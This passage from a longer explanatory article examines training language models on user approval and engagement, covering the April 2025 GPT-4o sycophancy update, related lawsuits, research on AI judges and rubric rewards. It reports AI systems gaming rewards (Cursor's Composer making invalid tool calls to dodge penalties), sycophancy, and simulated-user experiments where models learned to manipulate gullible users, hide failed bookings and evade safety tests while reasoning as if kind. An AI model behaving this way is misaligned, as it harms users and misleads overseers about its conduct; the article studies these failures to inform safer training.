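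Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers that users had criticised, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone, and trained the small models on the results. With the WildChat data, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised Vicuna's score on short, simple questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10, but lowered its score on the difficult requests from 28.0 to 23.4. Training on new answers to randomly chosen requests gave 28.7 on that second test, so the users' feedback added nothing there to what Vicuna gained from training on a stronger model's answers.

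One explanation is that complaints often contain new requests. A user might ask for a chart, for example, and only later ask for a label on the vertical axis. Training the model to add the label unprompted teaches it to guess at unstated wishes, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this makes it follow detailed instructions less closely.

Jin and colleagues had more success with a similar idea. They had Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rewrite its own answers using the user's next message, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites. The training examples included a summary of each user's tastes, drawn from past conversations. When an AI judge compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's originals, the untrained model won 32.5% of the time and the trained one 52.0%. A version trained on rewrites made without the user's message won 46.3% of the time, so roughly 70% of the improvement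 didn't require the feedback.

The method also relied heavily on a conventional reward model, which discarded rewrites that scored lower than the original, and on further quality checks. Training gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with this filtering, but only 2.5 without it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a method that uses no reward model or preference labels. It shows the model the user's follow-up message and trains it towards the answer it would have given if it had seen that message first. Such a method needs another defence against users who praise harmful answers or ask for something worse.

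### Training on accepted code

Programmers have to work with the code they accept, so their behaviour is more informative than a heart reaction to a chatbot's goodbye message. Companies that make coding tools have built some of the fastest training loops.

Cursor's Tab model skips the classifier and learns directly from what programmers do. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

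0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the best policy is to stay silent whenever the chance is below 25%. Each update needs data from the current model, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect that data. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer useless interruptions.

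*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent's engineers trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers ended up with. Their system records the text before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system takes whatever code is now between those two pieces of text as the correct answer. A language model trims this to the part needed at the time of the suggestion, and the completion model is trained to produce it. The acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

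This gives the model an example to imitate, which carries more information than a score. Dong and colleagues call the final code "irrefutable ground truth", which is too strong, since people move on to another file while the last one still has bugs. Part of the rise may also come from the team trimming the targets so that a programmer could check them in seconds, because short suggestions are easier to accept.

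In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues extended Cursor's approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. They argue that simulated tasks can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but not the person directing it. Cursor therefore collects reactions from real users, updates the model, tests it and can release a new version about every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

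The speed didn't prevent reward hacking. Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on a task it would probably fail. Training made such calls more common until Cursor began counting them as failures. In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

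Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in live use, because people who need working code will notice. That holds only if the reward reflects their annoyance, and in both cases it missed the model's failure. Cursor caught the drop in edits because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code. Meta's thumbs-up data had the opposite fault and penalised clarifying questions, because users gave their thumbs-up to the final answer instead. Whether a model learns to ask too many questions or too few can depend on when the product records a reaction.

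## What training on approval and engagement does to a model

Programmers usually find out that code is bad when it fails, but people who take bad advice about a marriage or a business may not find out until months after they gave the answer a thumbs-up, and some never do.

The argument against training on users' reactions is that users react to what they notice at once, such as warmth, confidence and agreement, while usefulness and harm often appear later. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a good reaction, so when pleasing people and helping them call for different answers, the model learns to please them.

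Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to quit their jobs and open a café, and their own figures show that the rent will exceed the takings. An encouraging answer gets a thumbs-up 70% of the time, and an answer that points out the problem gets one 40% of the time. If the developer uses the predicted chance of a thumbs-up as the reward, the encouraging answer's reward is 0.3 higher. At β = 0.1, training would turn a reference model that gives each answer half the time into a policy that gives the encouraging one 95% of the time. The reward depends only on what people clicked that day, so it doesn't change if they lose their savings a year later.

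For many requests the problem hardly arises. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula, for example, will like the one that works. The danger depends on how often the pleasant answer is wrong and how strongly the developer optimizes the model for approval or engagement.

The effect also depends on which reaction the developer counts. *Approval* is a user's stated judgement of an answer, given as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. *Engagement* is how much people use the product. The two can reward opposite behaviour. Meta's model learned from users' heart reactions to say a warm goodbye, while Chai's reward for continued conversation favoured replies that kept people talking. Neither signal measures users' welfare. Someone who solves a problem with one question and leaves without clicking anything has had excellent service, but the logs contain almost no sign of it.

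### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users excessively, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, described the training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift.

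A small change in reward weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the share of honest answers falls from 98% to 12%. The two answers score equally when the thumbs reward has a weight of one third. Several modest changes could together put the flattering answer ahead, even if none would alone. OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights or the results of removing each change in turn, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs reward contributed.

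OpenAI's standard tests of the new version looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

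As with Meta's hearts, the A/B test was a weak check on this fault, because its measures included the thumbs-up that OpenAI had just trained the model to earn.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised that it could block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and that it would add sycophancy tests and give testers' impressions more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes.

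### Return visits as a measure of success

In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues described how OpenAI had chosen that version. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a candidate called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics and chose HH.

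OpenAI trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and used return visits to choose between finished versions. Neither company account nor the investigation reports that return visits served as a reward in training. Choosing between versions puts much less pressure on a model than a reward does. Picking the best of five candidates conveys at most 2.3 bits of information, whereas a reward acts on every answer through thousands of updates. But a company repeats the choice with each release, and it chooses among models that training has already changed. If some candidates flatter more than others and flattery brings people back, the A/B test will tend to select the candidate that training has made most flattering.

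OpenAI had also trained on users' preferences before April. The Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to this training. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but daily use rose by what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

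This history helps explain why the rollback only partly solved the problem. The restored version, from late March, was among those that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI says its aim is "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is often a fair inference, since people stop using tools that don't help them. But return visits also rise when a lonely person comes to rely on a chatbot for company, and counting visits doesn't distinguish this from usefulness.

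OpenAI had some evidence of this problem before the April update. Its safety researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have contributed to these outcomes, or unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more. The researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea lapsed for months. ChatGPT now suggests breaks.

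In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI had to bring GPT-4o back because of the backlash, as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. According to Schechner and colleagues, he thinks the company has dealt with the worst effects of that approach and can now benefit from it.

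### The lawsuits

Courts will now examine some of these decisions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Florida sued in June over similar concerns. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits in the same week as the eight states, and many earlier private cases are now proceeding together in California.

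In the best-known private case, Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents' suit brings chatbot sycophancy before a jury, according to Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026), an article in the Italian trade press.

The published accounts support a narrower claim than the states make. They show that OpenAI trained on approval, tracked return visits, and released a version its own testers had doubts about, but not that anyone at the company set out to make people dependent. Whether there was such a plan may matter for legal intent, but it makes little difference to users, because a model can learn to flatter without one.

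### Learning which users to manipulate

The April update flattered almost everyone, so people noticed within days. A model that misbehaved only with the users who rewarded it would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could produce such a model.

The team started with a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the team trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, using a method that, unlike DPO, needs only single answers marked good or bad. The new model then talked to more simulated users.

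| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Supporting a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks |
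| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had rarely shown most of it. Training Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, gave similar results.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. The team then made the personal-problem setting more realistic by having only some users do so. Each prompt included background that suggested either a gullible, dependent person or an independent one. Even when just 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also target these users from other cues, without being told they were gullible.

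The exact solution to the RLHF objective shows why a model can learn to target even a small minority of gullible users. It gives the best policy separately for each prompt, and the prompt includes the user's background. The formula doesn't depend on how common such users are, although training may take longer to learn from rare cases. Suppose 2% of users are gullible, and honest advice pleases 30% of them and 60% of everyone else, while encouragement pleases 90% of the gullible users. Encouraging only the gullible users raises overall approval from 59.4% to 60.6%, which would look like a small, welcome improvement in an A/B test.

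Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to add examples from public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the personal-problem setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the extra examples, tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

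The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The team tried several versions, such as rating harm on a finer scale and using the rejected answers as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about whether a booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel, which the filter often let through. In other settings, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful answers, but the model still learned to give them from the borderline cases that remained.

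When the model reasoned privately before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who read this reasoning might think the model was being kind, even though training on the ratings had taught it to manipulate users.

The experiment's weak point is its simulated users, whose reactions the team wrote into their instructions. The researchers call the set-up for harmful advice unrealistic. The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harm, but it doesn't measure how many real users do. That number needn't be large to matter. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 1,000 users would on average contain fewer than one of them. ChatGPT's memory could also supply the kind of background that the experiment put into its prompts.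 OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

### What people prefer and how it affects them

Experiments with real people confirm that many like sycophantic answers, but the results differ on how strong the preference is. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version treated their behaviour as justified and the other as unjustified. People who used the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were also 25% surer that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They were about as likely to describe it as objective or fair as people who had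 used the critical version.

This shows that people prefer support to criticism, but the critical version was instructed to find them at fault. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a neutral comparison. In one of its studies, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people mostly said it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

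Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added a comparison with a model's ordinary behaviour, which is the comparison a developer most needs. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and measured how often it still had the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions and rated it.

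| Version | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

People rated their satisfaction with the accurate version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. They also found the accurate version less respectful than any of the others. But they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. Conversations with all four versions were about equally long, at three or four exchanges, so a developer who tracked only engagement would have missed the difference in approval. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, and people may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its accuracy.

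Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report the most reassuring evidence in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and asked which way they leaned. Some people chatted with an AI before deciding, and others decided alone. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with a chat than without one. On questions with a right answer, the chat made people more accurate. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the AI to drive people further apart.

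Conlon and Schwardmann think users discount the flattery and still learn from the information that comes with it. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened the convergence without reversing it. People also rated the more sycophantic AI's advice as less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use the same AI again.

These results are consistent with each other if approval rises with sycophancy up to roughly the level of today's models and then levels off. Training on approval would then not make the average model ever more flattering, but it would make it harder for developers to build a model that is franker than users like. The April update probably went past that level for many people, since the loudest reaction after its release was ridicule. Averages can also hide large differences in how much validation people want, as the simulated users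 show.

Harm may also be concentrated in personal matters, which the economic tasks mostly leave out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two academic groups, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a user's story of being persecuted or writing all of their romantic messages. Severe distortion of beliefs was possible in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

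Some users sent a message that Claude had written, then came back to the conversation and said they regretted it, typically with remarks like "I should have listened to my own intuition." Most users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still believed it. The study covered only what people said within a single conversation, and people who click a rating aren't typical users. Still, it found that some users approved of a response and later regretted it, while others never recognised the harm, and these two problems call for different remedies.

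### Waiting for a better judgement

After the April update, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Waiting to collect feedback gives the consequences of a response time to appear. The table shows how this could work for four imaginary users.

| What happened | Thumbs-up that day | Satisfied a month later | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot fixed a spreadsheet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
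| It said a business plan would fail, and the user dropped the plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| It wrote an angry message that the user sent and regretted | Yes | No | No |
| It confirmed a conspiracy theory that the user still believes | Yes | Yes | No |

Waiting a month corrects the second and third cases, where the user has since learned something, but not the fourth. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a quick reaction only to the extent that people discover how the answer affected them.

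Approval and engagement may also measure dependence. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They spent as much time with others as people who used a neutral chatbot, but were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A company that measured satisfaction with the chatbot after three weeks would have chosen the sycophantic version.

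Users' loyalty to GPT-4o raises the same difficulty. Some felt they had lost a friend when GPT-5 replaced it. GPT-4o may have suited them better, or they may have come to depend on it, and their satisfaction scores would have been high in either case.

Surveys can separate these possibilities better if they ask about the user's life instead of the product. The question about social satisfaction revealed a negative effect that ratings of the chatbot had missed. The effect was small, at 0.2 standard deviations, but by the standard formula a developer needs only about 400 respondents per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, the harder parts are waiting three weeks and getting answers from people who don't usually fill in surveys, who may be the ones doing badly. A survey also works better as a test of a finished version than as a reward,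 because its results don't show which of a hundred answers made the difference.

### Limits, and signals that only find faults

Another fix is to keep approval as a reward but add a hard limit, so that an answer that fails a test of honesty or safety gets no credit for approval. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in approval outweighs any loss of honesty, as in the example of the April update. Meta's researchers suggested a similar limit for hearts.

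The limit works only as well as the test that enforces it. The filter in Williams and colleagues' booking task was such a limit, and training produced a form of manipulation that passed it. OpenAI's new rule for blocking launches applies the limit later, to whole versions of a model. This gives bad behavior far fewer chances to pass, because the test covers a handful of candidates rather than thousands of updates. But a test made of standard questions would still miss a model that misbehaves only with particular users. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, which only the developer can do.

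The most cautious option is to keep users' reactions out of training and use them to find faults. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Staff can read those conversations, work out the cause and fix it, without rewarding the model for avoiding complaints. Complaints exposed the problem with the April update within two days. But because someone has to investigate each conversation, this approach gives up most of the volume that makes behavioural signals attractive. If harmful conversations get more approval than average, developers should also review a sample of conversations that users liked, especially from people who use the product for many hours a day.

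### Whose judgement to trust

None of this makes paid annotators better judges than users in general. A user knows what they meant to ask, what they have already tried and whether the answer worked, and is affected by the result. An annotator sees a stranger's question for a few minutes and applies a company's guidelines. Those guidelines may reflect what experts think is good for people, but most of the experts in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey were wrong about how a sycophantic adviser would affect decisions. Adults also choose warm doctors and encouraging friends, and respecting them means that a company needs a better reason than its own taste to override such preferences.

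That argument is strongest when users can see the results of an answer, but some answers change the judgement users would need to assess them, and the argument is weakest there. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues became more certain that they were in the right, and they called the chatbot fair. Asking them whether its advice was good would mostly have measured how well it had persuaded them.

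Whatever their expertise, annotators are harder than users for a model to exploit individually. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share. With users, it can adapt to each person's history. Annotators lose this advantage when they chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's did in Bai and colleagues' project.

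A developer could therefore ask users whether an answer did what they wanted, and ask someone else whether it was true and safe. The second judge needs to be better than an ordinary reward model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained specifically to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and on artificial prompts it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices.

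## AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks as substitutes

A language model can serve as that second judge. It compares two answers in seconds, and its verdict doesn't depend on whether the user enjoyed them. A developer can also give the judge a checklist, called a rubric, so that it marks specific points instead of overall quality. In mathematics and programming, ordinary software can often check an answer without a judge. These methods remove the wait for annotators and need no data from users. People still have to write the instructions, checklist or tests, and a policy can learn to score well on these while neglecting anything they omit.

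### Constitutional AI

The best-known early use of AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human annotator, is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted a model that refuses harmful requests, without paying people to label answers as harmful. Instead, they wrote 16 short principles for each of two training stages. Under one of them, the model acting as judge picks the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

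The first stage starts with a model trained on human feedback solely to be helpful. In one example, a user requests help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's answer recommends an app. The developer prompts the model to criticise that answer using a randomly chosen principle, and it generates a criticism that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. The developer then prompts it for a new version, which advises against the hack. The team ran four rounds of criticism and rewriting on each of about 183,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites and on ordinary helpful answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were still generally less harmful.

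The second stage is RLHF with an AI model as the judge of harmlessness. The fine-tuned model writes two answers, and another model uses a principle to judge which is better. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the label, so a doubtful case might count as 0.6 to 0.4 instead of a clear win. The team trained a reward model on 183,000 of these labels for harmlessness and 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, all of which still came from people, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

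Crowd-workers found the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human labels, and equally helpful. It also hardly ever gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", a common fault of Anthropic's earlier model. But the comparison put the human labels at some disadvantage, because the people who produced them were asked only about harm, which rewarded evasion, while the people who tested the finished models were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI judges are better than people. It does show a practical advantage, since a developer that changes its mind about evasion can rewrite a principle and run the judge again without buying new labels.

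Too much training led to over-optimisation here too, and the model became harsh or added the same comforting phrases to most replies. For example, when a user asked whether white people were superior, it rejected the idea and then assured the user of their worth. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting principles to discourage overreaction and by making the judge's labels less extreme.

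### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels on equal terms, which Anthropic hadn't done. They used a large version of PaLM 2 as the judge. Given instructions, a text and two candidate answers, it generated its reasoning and a probability for each answer. The team trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels, trained a policy against each, and asked people to evaluate both policies.

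| People's verdict on the policy | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the fine-tuned model, summaries | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Preferred to the fine-tuned model, helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the AI-trained policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue, which are effectively ties. The AI labels cost about $0.06 each, against $0.67 for a person. That estimate used GPT-4's prices in 2023 and assumed that the judge read each pair twice:

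2 × (830 tokens read × $0.00003 + 61 tokens written × $0.00006) ≈ $0.057

The AI judge's choice depended partly on the order of the answers. When the team swapped them, the large judge chose the same position again in 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so in 56%. The team therefore had the judge read each pair in both orders and averaged the two results, which cancels this bias.

Lee and colleagues' large AI judge agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while annotators agree with one another 73–77% of the time. This doesn't show that it judged better than a person, because it was tested only on pairs where the annotator had been confident, which are presumably easier. On helpful dialogue, its agreement with human labels was at most 69%.

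Even a poor judge could be useful. The smallest model agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but people still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the fine-tuned model 68% of the time. The team also tried removing the reward model and having this small judge score every new answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time. Direct scoring avoids training a reward model on answers that the policy soon stops giving, but the developer has to run the judge on every answer in training.

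### How well AI judges agree with people

Recent results depend heavily on what the judge is asked. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, had people and an AI judge decide whether replies broke a given rule. It reports that the judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time.

AI judges have more trouble with finer distinctions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to classify how models respond when users disagree with them. On most questions, the judge matched 84–96% of the verdicts on which two human coders agreed. It matched only 44.9% when it had to sort what happened to the model's original claim into four categories. Reducing the categories to two, kept or dropped, raised this to 85.2%. The human coders also disagreed often about the four categories, so much of the difficulty came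 from the question itself.

AI judges do less well on expert work. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges scored legal reasoning about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Their scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average score from three human annotators. The annotators gave nearly everything high marks, which left little variation to predict, so the judges may be somewhat better than those figures suggest.

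An AI judge can also rank models well while being unreliable about single answers. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team had AI judges mark web pages that eight models had built for 671 tasks. The judges' ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, but the judges agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. (The comparisons presumably allowed ties, since guessing between two options would do better.) Averaging over hundreds of tasks reduces random errors but not a consistent bias towards one kind of answer.

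LLM judges are suspected of preferring their own output. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured their own answers, or those of models from the same family. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring how much more often a judge prefers its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from a comparable model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had judges score selections instead of written text to avoid differences in writing style. The preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

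Developers can avoid part of an AI judge's bias towards its own model family by hiding who wrote each answer. A fixed bonus for that family matters little in reinforcement learning anyway, because the policy usually wrote all the answers being compared, so the bonus cancels out. A preference for phrasing familiar to the judge is a bigger problem. Some of the policy's answers will contain more of that phrasing than others, so training would move the policy towards the judge's style.

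### AI preferences and online votes

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared AI preferences with votes on 1.17 million answers from Quora, Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Popular questions attract more votes, so the team ranked each answer only against others to the same question, then divided the answers into four levels. They asked language models to write an answer aimed at each level. Another model scored the real and AI answers for logic, emotional appeal and expression.

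When the target was more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. The real answers with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal and memorable phrasing, and very slightly less explicit reasoning. Four AI judges also ranked real answers, one from each vote level. They picked the answer with the most votes only 8–16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A simple statistical model based on the three kinds of score picked it 43.5% of the time, though it had been trained on real votes.

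Votes are also an imperfect measure of an answer's quality, because they depend partly on when it appeared and who happened to see it. A good joke can easily get more votes than a correct explanation. Zhang and colleagues also asked 100 people to compare AI answers with real ones. People preferred the AI answers in 60.4% of the comparisons, although they thought the real answer looked more human in 93.3% of them. Their choices in direct comparisons therefore also differed from what votes might suggest, so the AI judges didn't necessarily choose worse answers when they failed to predict votes. But a developer can't assume that an AI judge can predict what a particular audience will like.

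### Splitting a judgement into criteria

An AI judge that gives an answer 7 out of 10 has to decide for itself what matters. A rubric makes that decision in advance. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each question has its own list of criteria, a judge marks each one as met or not, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

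Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall is worth 0.9.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer gives 780 milliequivalents as the full correction but recommends about 150, because correcting too fast is risky. The table shows this question's rubric applied to three invented answers. The brief one recommends 150, explains why, and tells the doctor to treat the cause of the acidity. The padded one covers every point in the rubric but adds that there is no need to look for a cause. The third is just as thorough but gives the dose as 1,500, with an extra zero.

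| Criterion | Weight | Brief | Padded | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains why the correction is partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notes how severe the acidity is | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
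| Doesn't omit the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.49** | **1.00** | **0.81** |

The padded answer gets full marks because the rubric has no criterion for the cause. The answer with the tenfold overdose scores higher than the brief one because its points on easier criteria make up for the wrong dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this kind of compensation as a source of reward hacking in weighted sums. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

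Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score, which worked better than adding up weights. The score can then reflect that a wrong dose ruins an answer, but the developer can't see exactly how the judge reached it. The next table compares training signals by the policy's result on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. All three rubric methods in the table used a single score.

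| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score out of 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric by AI, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric by AI, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

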